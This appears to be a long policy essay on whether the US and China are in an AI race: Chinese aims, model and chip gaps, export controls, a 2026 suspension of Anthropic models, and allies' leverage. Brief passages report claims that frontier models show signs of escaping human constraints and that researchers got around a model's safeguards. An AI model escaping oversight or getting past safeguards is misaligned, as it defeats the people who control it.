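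Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the US Action Plan came out. She recalls a Chinese participant saying that its opening words about "global dominance" made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. American rhetoric could plausibly influence Chinese policy in this way, but this is one person's remark, and it does not show that any Chinese decision changed.

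Stronger evidence would be Chinese officials citing American talk of superintelligence when they propose new programmes. Researchers would also have to separate the effect of that talk from the effects of chip controls and of progress in the technology itself, since a government might start to take AGI seriously because American politicians keep talking about it or because it has seen what the latest models can do.

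### The missile gap and the Nazi bomb

Critics of the narrative often compare it with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when the United States rushed to overtake a Soviet lead that did not exist. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) adds that the government sidelined doubts from the US Army and Navy and kept the true number of Soviet missiles secret for years. The rush to build missiles hastened the situation in which a president may have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

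The comparison fits AI imperfectly because the missiles were hidden in a closed country, while anyone can download and test China's best open-weight models. American estimates of Chinese ability are therefore much less likely to be as badly wrong as the missile estimates were. Unreleased models are harder to judge, and the computer scientist Missy Cummings has warned that states could fake advances in AI and lead rivals to waste money copying them.

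The same article offers a closer parallel for the question of a government's intentions, which outsiders cannot directly observe. Many of the scientists who worked on the atomic bomb feared that Germany was building one too, but Hitler decided against an all-out effort in June 1942 because his advisers expected it to take too long to affect the war. The Manhattan Project continued, used 0.4% of American economic output in 1944 and produced secrets that helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb sooner.

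The Bulletin article still argues that the scientists were right to start, given what they knew in 1942. A country can reasonably prepare for a threat that turns out not to exist, but it shouldn't stop checking whether the threat is real once the programme is under way, or ignore evidence that the rival is doing something else. In the American AI debate, checking would mean finding out whether China has committed money, chips and people to superintelligence on the scale of a national programme.

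### Sincere belief and real rivalry

Many people who tell the story believe it. Werner criticises the companies' rhetoric, but she finds that Altman and Amodei's early writings show a deep conviction that the winner of the AI race would take everything. She shares their view that AI is too powerful to let rivals gain the advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*. The fund grew to manage more than $1.5 billion, with much of it invested in energy, chips and data centres. This gives him a financial interest in the build-out he recommends, but someone who sincerely expected superintelligence would probably make the same investments.

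The rivalry is also real. China openly sought leadership in its 2017 plan, and its developers compete with American ones for customers around the world. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves wrote that the rhetoric reflected "real shifts in strategy". A lawmaker can worry about Chinese cyberattacks or dependence on Chinese technology without believing that the race will have a permanent winner.

This is a good reply to the claim that the whole story is propaganda, but it gives much less support to the strong version, in which both countries are racing towards superintelligence and the loser never recovers. Competition in chips or hacking is evidence of rivalry, but companies have used the urgency of the strong version to oppose privacy, antitrust and safety-testing laws that would have had little effect on such a contest.

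### Did the story change policy?

Politicians often mention China when they defend decisions they would have made anyway. To show that the story of a race with China changed a policy, a historian would need evidence that officials would otherwise have chosen differently. Private records from before the decision would be more useful than speeches made after it. Comparing cases where lobbyists made the same argument and got different results would also help.

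By this standard, the evidence is strongest for Biden's chip controls. They hurt important American companies, so business lobbying does not explain them well. Some of the people who designed them had studied the strategic importance of advanced AI for years, and what officials told reporters in private matched their public policy. But the controls also had an ordinary military purpose, and an administration worried only about Chinese weapons might have restricted many of the same chips.

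The evidence that the race narrative led to deregulation is weaker. Trump revoked Biden's order before R1 could have influenced him, and the Senate rejected the moratorium almost unanimously despite a campaign based on fear of China. California passed SB 53, a less demanding law on frontier AI, a year after its governor vetoed SB 1047. The public has not turned against regulation either. In a survey of seven countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States. The race narrative might still have reduced American support. Researchers could test this by showing the argument to a random half of survey respondents.

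The clearest case of a leader citing the race as his reason for a decision came on May 21, 2026, when Trump postponed signing an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reported that the order was expected to create a voluntary framework for the government to see AI models before their release. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want anything to "get in the way of that lead", according to Mitchell's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* (2026).

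Even in this case, China was one of several arguments against the order. Fortune (2026) described efforts by technology billionaires to persuade Trump to back away from the order. David Sacks, who had left his official post but still attended briefings on the order, believed that federal regulation would help China, hurt American companies and delay AI's benefits. Trump also mentioned jobs and said he disliked "certain aspects" of the text. Drafts of the order and notes from the briefings might show whether the China argument changed Trump's mind or was a convenient explanation for a decision he had made for other reasons.

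Nor did the China argument always win, since the same administration asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back models with strong hacking abilities.

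## Whether China is racing to superintelligence

People who argue against slowing down AI development usually assume that China is trying to build superintelligence first. Public evidence suggests that the Chinese state mainly wants useful AI throughout its economy. Several Chinese companies say they are aiming for AGI, but they have much less money and compute than their American rivals.

### What the state is paying for

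In April 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. Chan (2026) writes in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that they want to use AI as a general-purpose technology to improve many industries and services. The government's AI+ Initiative promotes AI in manufacturing, health care, science, education and public administration. The State Council's August 2025 guideline for the initiative sets adoption targets that a country could meet without training the world's best model: AI devices and agents should reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

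China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) has similar priorities. Chan reports that one of them is "embodied AI", which Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi (2025) describe as systems that make their own decisions, act in the physical world and learn from the results. Humanoid robots are the most familiar example, though many can still only do narrow tasks such as greeting visitors. The plan also calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American-led export controls, especially on semiconductors.

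Chan compares the chip effort to the Manhattan Project, but there is no known equivalent for AGI. Writing in The Wire China in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of major state investment in such a project. The policies they described instead increase the supply of compute and data to companies of all sizes. Chips are scarce in China, so a government determined to reach superintelligence first would have a strong reason to pool them in a single project. Instead, they are spread among companies that compete fiercely with each other.

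Beijing has even made it harder for these companies to buy chips. After the United States allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, the Chinese government required buyers to get approval. Graylin cites remarks by US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggesting that, by spring 2026, Nvidia had not sold any there. A government that expected to lose everything if it reached superintelligence second would probably have let its companies buy the chips freely. Beijing appears to care more about having its own chip industry, although China would also need that industry if it later decided to race.

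### Beijing's warnings about loss of control

Chinese officials spoke more openly about the dangers of advanced AI in 2026. In July, Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, reported a speech in which Xi Jinping compared AI to a swift horse that should run both fast and steadily. In September, the government issued its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, as China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reported. The framework says AI may show a self-accelerating trend, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

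On November 3, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (ifeng, 2026) quotes Wang Ruomeng, an official at the agency, as saying that developers should disclose risks, incidents and security flaws. Wang also promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under looser rules. The five-year plan had already called for these sandboxes. The agency therefore wants more control over AI but is also trying to limit the burden on developers.

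The strongest warning appeared on November 16 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026) says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals people don't expect and even threaten human survival. The China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a forum post by jacquesthibs (2026).

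It is less clear that the essay marks a change in policy. jacquesthibs notes that some people may read it as the journal's own view, and that some Chinese readers take the term for "intelligence explosion" loosely to mean a burst of progress. But the warning was probably deliberate, since *Qiushi*'s website repeated it on November 27.

The *Qiushi* essay recommends clear red lines and human control, but it does not call for slower development. It also recommends giving companies room to experiment, and it criticises unnamed countries for their export controls. It suggests that rival countries begin cooperating on less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, but it does not list loss of control among them.

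Thorbecke reports that Beijing has also rejected some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argues that Chinese leaders' more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. In *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (2026), Rapley expects Beijing to tell Washington to slow work on its own models if it is worried about them.

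These statements are good evidence that Chinese officials know about the risk of losing control of AI. They are weaker evidence about whether China will race, because a government that believes in an intelligence explosion has reason both to fear one and to want its own country to reach it first.

### What the companies want

Some Chinese companies have ambitions similar to those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Chan names DeepSeek and Alibaba among those that talk about achieving AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

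Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie considers recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI but warns that it could create new risks for human oversight, according to Li's *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (2026). jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". In September, 35 Chinese researchers described five levels of self-improving AI, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026).

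jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese AI companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they take AGI seriously but not yet artificial superintelligence. Wu's speech is an exception, although a chief executive can announce a distant goal without organising the company around it.

Chinese companies spend much less than American ones. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Chan compares this with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft alone spent in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, an average per company of about nine times Alibaba's annual figure.

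Smaller developers depend heavily on ordinary sales. Graylin reports that Zhipu earns more than 60% of its revenue by installing models on business customers' own computers, while MiniMax earns about 70% from international customers who use its models over the internet. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July because it lacked the compute to serve them.

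Low spending does not prove that these companies have modest aims. Export controls limit the chips they can buy, and investors offer them less money. Anthropic points out that leading Chinese developers name a lack of compute as a main obstacle to better models. A company that wanted superintelligence and one that only wanted a good chatbot might spend similar amounts if neither could get more chips.

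### Races in efficiency, adoption and physical machines

Chan thinks Chinese developers and policymakers are concentrating on other races, an argument he first made in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

One approach is to get more out of each chip. Many Chinese models use a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only part of the model for each token. *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (Zhou Li, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion at a time, less than 4% of the total. Developers also store parameters as less precise numbers, a technique called quantization. Cutting each number from 16 bits to 4 reduces the memory it needs by three quarters, though the model may become less accurate. American companies use the same methods, but Chinese companies depend on them more.

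A push for efficiency is hard to separate from a race to AGI, because it helps both companies that want a cheap product and those that want superintelligence. If a developer can serve its customers with half as many chips, it can use the rest to train a better model.

In the race for adoption, Chinese developers gain users by publishing their models' weights. Research by MIT and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, cited by ifeng, found that Chinese open models had 17.1% of worldwide downloads over a year and American ones had 15.8%. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. But downloads do not show how much people use a model. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* doubts that China is ahead in adoption, because surveys that use different criteria contradict each other.

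China's advantage is clearest in physical machines. Graylin puts China's share of the world's industrial robot installations at 54%, and the Chinese company Unitree says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. American companies lead in self-driving cars and in some of the AI models that control robots, but Chan expects them to have more trouble mass-producing machines.

A country that succeeded in all three could become much richer and stronger without reaching any finish line. Rapley compares the American effort to a sprint and the Chinese one to a marathon. The comparison fits the two governments better than the companies, since some Chinese companies are trying to sprint too.

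### How far behind Chinese models are

Recent estimates of the gap range from about two months to seven months. Raschka counted how many days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already achieved. On December 3, the figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days. The research group Epoch AI (2026) looked only at cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Graylin and Chan compare the best Chinese and American models more generally.

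| Source | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | Overall scores of open-weight and closed models | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Chan | April 2026 | Leading Chinese and American models on many benchmarks | Several months or more |
| Graylin | Spring 2026 | Leading Chinese and American models | 2 to 3 months |

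A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Graylin says the gap between the US and China was once 12 to 14 months.

These estimates differ partly because a model can be better at some tasks than others. A developer that has concentrated on coding may do well on an overall index and still be far behind in hacking. Even within cybersecurity, the choice of test matters. Zhou reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on part of the CyberGym benchmark, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5. That part tests a model's ability to find flaws in code it is allowed to inspect, which is only one of the skills needed to break into a well-defended network.

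Raschka and Epoch AI also compare open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, almost twice as far as Kimi, so this lag doesn't measure the gap between the two countries. A measure of open-weight models would understate China's capabilities if a Chinese company kept a stronger model private. It also ignores unreleased American models, which makes China look closer to the frontier than it is.

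A Chinese model can also come close to the frontier at release and be well behind six weeks later. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that this was above GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both at 53, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). American companies had released stronger models in the meantime.

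Long-term trends are harder to measure because tests go out of date. Cloutier and colleagues warn against using one set of benchmarks for models from different years. If the best models all score near 100% on an old test, they look about equally capable, even though a harder test might reveal a large gap.

### How far behind China is in chips

The gap in compute is much larger. In May 2025, the United States had about five times as much AI computing power as China, according to Segal's figures. Anthropic cites an estimate that American access to compute could grow to about 11 times that of China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions.

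Estimates of Chinese chip production can seem contradictory. Chan reports that Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia held at least 90% before 2023. Huawei was expected to make 750,000 of its latest Ascend chips in 2026, and its Chinese competitor Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 AI chips. Yet Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

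The figures are compatible because they measure different things. The 41% is a share of the Chinese market, which export controls have largely closed to Nvidia's best products. The 4% compares the total processing performance of the chips Huawei and Nvidia make for the world market, and each Nvidia chip is much more powerful. The 4% could also fall while Huawei's production grew. It would drop to 2% if Huawei doubled its output in 2027 and Nvidia quadrupled its own.

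Neither figure measures how much compute Chinese developers can use, because they also have Nvidia chips from before the controls, smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. An estimate of a country's total computing power is meant to include some of these, but smuggled chips and foreign rentals are hard to count.

China's main bottleneck is manufacturing advanced chips. Its chipmakers cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so they use older machines and repeat the printing process, which costs more and ruins more chips. Even so, they aim to raise production of advanced chips from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers (silicon discs that each hold many chips) a year within one or two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but commercial use is probably years away.

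Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with a fraction of the compute. Chan attributes this to better algorithms as well as smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation. Anthropic expects an advantage in chips to compound, which would make it harder for Chinese developers to stay this close.

### Chinese critics of the race idea

Some Chinese scholars reject the idea of a race altogether. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls it "deeply misleading" in *Beyond the AI Race*. She argues that AI still depends on supply chains, researchers and open-source software that cross national borders. She also thinks the idea of a race rewards speed over safety and leads each side to see the other's precautions as hostile.

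Xiao is especially worried about accidents. If an AI system malfunctions and damages another country's network, that country may mistake it for an attack and have little time to find out what happened. She suggests steps the two countries could take while still competing: exchanging methods for testing AI, practising how to respond to accidents and agreeing on how to contact each other during one.

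A Chinese AI expert made a similar point about aims at a meeting in Tokyo in December 2025. According to *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025), the expert said that some people in China are interested in AGI but that it does not drive Party policy or most investment. The expert is anonymous, and Kulacki's organisation, the Union of Concerned Scientists, co-hosted the meeting to encourage cooperation.

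Other Chinese writers use the language of a race. Zhou describes an escalating contest between models and says the gap between China and the United States keeps narrowing. But the contest he describes is over products, energy and industrial strength, and he does not claim the winner would permanently dominate the world.

### Reasons to doubt the reassuring account

American officials have good reasons not to rely on Chinese statements. Scholars in China may be reluctant to contradict their government, and Beijing would benefit if foreigners considered its AI plans harmless and relaxed their export controls. China could also be running a secret project. A research group would be easier to hide than the data centres needed to train a superintelligent system, and an early project might not need such large data centres yet.

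The Chinese state has been interested in general AI for years. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* examined about 30 organisations working on conventional AI, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces, and concluded that China saw this work, which followed from the 2017 plan, as leading towards general AI. This weakens the claim that Chinese policymakers do not care about AGI, though a state can fund research on a distant goal without rushing to reach it.

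Distillation shows that some Chinese developers want to stay close to the frontier and will break their rivals' rules to do so. That is consistent with hoping to build superintelligence, but at least as consistent with wanting to sell a cheap imitation. Distillation also doesn't account for all of China's progress. Chan points to original research that American experts recognise, such as DeepSeek's method for handling long texts with less computation.

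Military use is a more serious concern. Anthropic says the Chinese military is already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and for offensive hacking. Chinese strategists hope AI will help their military catch up with the American military and eventually surpass it. The United States therefore has reason to worry about Chinese AI even if Beijing never seeks superintelligence. But a military can improve its drones with models several months old, so these purchases are not evidence of a race to be first.

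The strongest reason for doubt is that Beijing's aims could change. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that experts said for years that China was not "AGI-pilled". Thompson thought it worth asking a dozen specialists again in September. The AI+ Initiative dates from a time when many of China's policy advisers doubted that AGI was near. Since then, AI has proved famous mathematical conjectures and broken into well-defended networks, and the Party's journal now discusses an intelligence explosion.

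If Chinese leaders decided to race, they could redirect the industry quickly. Graylin emphasises how independent Chinese AI companies are, but he accepts that the state can direct them when it sees a critical national interest. The state has already pushed some of them to adapt their models to Chinese chips. The supply of chips would slow a race, because new chip factories and the machines inside them take years to build. Electricity would be a minor constraint, since China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025 alone.

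Several of the early signs would be visible from abroad. Beijing might let its companies buy as many Nvidia chips as they could get, take chips from some developers and give them to others, or build data centres far larger than its consumer and industrial AI needed. Any of these would be better evidence that China is racing to superintelligence than another strong model from Moonshot or DeepSeek.

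## Whether other countries are bystanders

The story of a two-country race treats everyone else as a bystander. People who use the word often mix up three claims:

- Other countries lack the means to build frontier AI. According to CFR's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, the leaders who met at an AI summit in New Delhi this year want some control over the AI their countries depend on, but their capacity to get it is "very much in doubt". Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, goes further. He argues that no state except the United States and China can secure every layer of the technology for itself, however much it spends.
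- Other countries have no influence over AI. Analysts and officials usually assume this rather than argue for it. Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, describes how people treat international AI policy as "a tale of two cities". The Biden administration divided the world into three tiers for buying advanced chips, and told the affected governments at a fairly low level.
- Other countries ought to have a say, because they bear the risks. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, complains that they have little say in how companies build and test AI or in how governments regulate it.

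A country without a frontier model can still have influence, and even a country with no influence can deserve a say. At the G7 summit in June, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that all democratic countries should have access to the most advanced models, according to his official website, PM India (2026). Access alone would make those countries customers, with no say in how companies develop the models.

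### What other countries depend on

According to Segal, the United States and China had about 90% of the world's AI computing power in May 2025. Most private AI investment goes to the United States. Stanford University's AI Index put the 2024 totals at $109 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain, which ranked third.

Researchers are harder to assign to a country, because many train in one and work in another. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London, for example, but Google bought it in 2014. He joined the G7 leaders for lunch in June as the head of an American company's AI laboratory.

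American companies make the most powerful models, and most foreign users reach them over the internet. The main alternative is to download an open-weight model, and the best of those are Chinese. France has its own developer, Mistral, and the heads of AI laboratories in Japan, Germany, Italy and Britain were also at the G7 lunch, according to Axios' *New global order* (2026).

A company or its government can withdraw a model that customers use over the internet, but not an open model they have already downloaded. Späth calls open models "the great equalizer, for now", because they have repeatedly caught up with the frontier within months. He thinks most states can get all the AI they need without training a frontier model, and should focus on choosing whom to depend on.

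How much a country loses when it is cut off from the best AI systems depends on the gap between those systems and cheaper alternatives, which Winter-Levy (2026) calls the "frontier premium" in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*. A three-month gap may hardly matter to a company that uses AI to write reports, but it could put a bank in serious trouble if hackers attack it with a newer model. Open models are further behind in cybersecurity than on general tests.

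### How Washington cut off two models

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing security flaws. In early June, it added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including India, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, as reported in Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India*.

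Anthropic released two newer models on June 9, Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners. They were the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards. Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to AI Central, in *Investor and Informant*. At least five other companies also contacted officials that day or the next.

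At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including its own foreign employees. Because Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process. Its later tests showed that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, could find the same software flaws that Fable had found in Amazon's report. If these tests are right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could get from a Chinese competitor. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result,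 though it says government testers agreed that Fable's safeguards were extremely strong.

The order surprised allies partly because the administration had been urging the world to use American AI. In *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, Stanciuc (2026) called the order a reversal. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* that a European Commission spokesperson said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" and described the cybersecurity risks of new models as a shared challenge that went beyond any single jurisdiction.

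At the G7 summit in Évian, France, from June 15 to 17, President Emmanuel Macron forcefully urged the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself. The leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to American models, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. These partners could be countries or companies, according to a Reuters report cited in The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). Sam Altman told the leaders that OpenAI respected their sovereignty but would follow American law.

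Washington restored access in stages. On June 26, it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its international partners (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed the conditions in a letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the US government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

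This is strong evidence that allies depend on decisions made in Washington, but it does little to show that they can influence those decisions. Access returned within two weeks of Macron's plea, but none of the conditions in Lutnick's letter concerned allied governments, and American organisations got Mythos back first. The administration also had a domestic reason to settle quickly, because Americans had lost Fable too.

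A future cut-off might not put the same pressure on Washington. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. If companies can do this reliably, the government could cut off foreign nationals without interrupting Americans' access.

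### The makers of one chip

Other countries have more power over the hardware. Nvidia designs its H200 chip in California but has no factory to make it. The Taiwanese company TSMC prints the circuits on silicon wafers, many of them from Japan. TSMC coats each wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical made mainly by Japanese companies such as JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo. It then exposes the wafer to extreme ultraviolet light in a machine that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The machine contains mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and a light source developed by ASML's subsidiary in San Diego.

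Printing the many layers of a chip takes months. To run large AI models, the processor also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it, which supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of this memory, and the American company Micron is their main competitor.

Each of these steps is a chokepoint, where a few suppliers are in control and others cannot soon replace them. A shortage at any one step limits how many chips the industry can finish. For example, if Korean companies made 80% of the memory and stopped selling it, the industry could finish only a fifth as many chips, no matter how many processors TSMC had made.

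The suppliers differ in how quickly they could cause trouble and what it would cost them. The timings below are rough, since no government has tried a complete stop:

| Supplier | When a stop would start to hurt | What the supplier would lose | What Washington could use against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands: lithography machines | Months if ASML stopped repairs, years if it only stopped selling new machines | Its largest customers, including TSMC and Samsung | American parts in the machines |
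| Japan: photoresist and wafers | Weeks to months, as stocks ran out | Customers, who would look for other suppliers | Japan's reliance on American military protection |
| South Korea: memory | Weeks to months | Very profitable sales, some of them to Micron | Military protection, and permits to equip Korean factories in China |
| Taiwan: fabrication | Weeks to months, as finished chips ran out | Much of TSMC's income, which comes mainly from American customers | American tools in TSMC's factories, and Taiwan's need for help against China |

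Taiwan has the most powerful chokepoint but probably the least freedom to use it, because it relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion. TSMC now makes advanced chips in Arizona too, so the United States will gradually need Taiwan less. If the Dutch had ASML stop servicing its machines, the disruption would reach factories in Taiwan and South Korea first, and American AI companies only later.

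Japan has tried a milder version of this pressure. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, including photoresist. The rules took effect within days of the announcement, but Korean factories kept running while companies found other suppliers and began to replace some imports with domestic products. Japan eased the controls in 2023. A government can restrict supplies quickly at a chokepoint, but doing so gives its customers a strong reason to avoid depending on it again.

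Cutting off chip supplies also works much more slowly than cutting off access to models. Anthropic switched off Fable on the day it received the order, but American data centres would keep running on the chips they already had. If the American stock of AI chips doubles every year, six months without new chips would leave it about 29% smaller than it would otherwise have been. That would seriously delay the next generation of models, but Washington would have those six months to respond.

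### Who controls the Dutch machines?

So far, Washington has made more use of these chokepoints than the countries where they are located. American law claims authority over some foreign products made with American technology. In 2020, the United States used this authority to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, and in 2024 it restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, including memory made in South Korea. American officials also pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from shipping its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and the Dutch government has never allowed those shipments.

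The latest dispute concerns the MATCH Act, a bipartisan proposal in Congress to tighten the rules on selling chipmaking equipment to China. In November, the Dutch government called the proposal's reach over ASML's sales there unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The government cited sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026).

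The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress, warning that the United States could undermine the technological advantage it wanted to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). The warning is plausible, since earlier controls also gave China a reason to develop its own equipment. Despite Dutch protests, by December 9 Congress had included a version of the proposal in the American defence bill that would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions (Stan, *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act*, 2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was lobbying against it in Washington.

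The Netherlands has machines that both the United States and China want, but it is fighting for permission to sell more of them to China, not threatening to withhold them from America's suppliers. Leicht thinks such a threat might appeal to a desperate government, even though it could go against Dutch and European economic interests. Washington might not believe a threat that would do the Netherlands so much harm unless the country was already in serious trouble.

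### Customers, laws and electricity

Foreign customers also have commercial influence. Macron warned that American AI companies could lose value if someone could switch off access to their models, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026). The warning was serious for Anthropic because it had recently filed for an IPO. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the risk of another shutdown could also worry investors.

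Anthropic could lose large foreign contracts, such as the one with India's Tata Consultancy Services, which has agreed to give Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries. But Anthropic's strongest competitors, where a departing customer might go, are also American, and the US government restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in the same month. Foreign customers can therefore put more pressure on one company than on the United States.

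Governments can also regulate what companies sell in their countries. The European Commission believes its existing laws on AI and cybersecurity can help it manage the risks of new models. Leicht points out that if much of the world adopted rules that slowed the spread of AI, American and Chinese companies would still have their home markets. But they would expect less revenue, and investors might pay for fewer data centres. Other countries could slow frontier development this way without building models themselves, but their citizens would wait longer for useful products.

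Britain can influence AI safety by testing models before release. Its AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, when Anthropic could still fix any problems the institute found. This influence depends on Anthropic's willingness to share its models.

The United Arab Emirates is Leicht's best example of a country that bargained well. It had money for chips and enough energy to run them. In 2025, the Trump administration scrapped Biden's three-tier system, and Leicht believes the immediate reason was a deal with the Emirates that the old rules would have blocked. He calls this the only success of "serious AI geopolitics by a middle power" that is partly public. The administration also disliked the Biden rules for other reasons, so it may have been ready to scrap them anyway.

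Talent gives countries less bargaining power because researchers choose where to work. But the June order showed how much American companies rely on foreigners. If it had stayed in force, Anthropic would have had to deny some of its employees access to its best models.

Leicht's main complaint in 2025 was that governments did not notice what was at stake. India's place in Biden's second tier threatened its plans for more computing power, and European Union members were split between tiers, yet neither caused much public reaction. After the 2026 cut-off, by contrast, leaders raised the issue at the G7 within days, and some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch". In October, Reiners (2026) wrote in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* that the shutdown had increased Europe's desire for AI sovereignty. These reactions are good evidence of greater awareness,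 but they don't show how much European governments would spend to become less dependent.

### Poorer countries

Most poorer countries have no company like ASML or TSMC, and their markets are too small for one government to change what a frontier company does. In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, Leicht expects low-income countries to have particularly little leverage. Some have been moving into more skilled digital work, but this may not help them, because AI could disrupt that work sooner than most other work.

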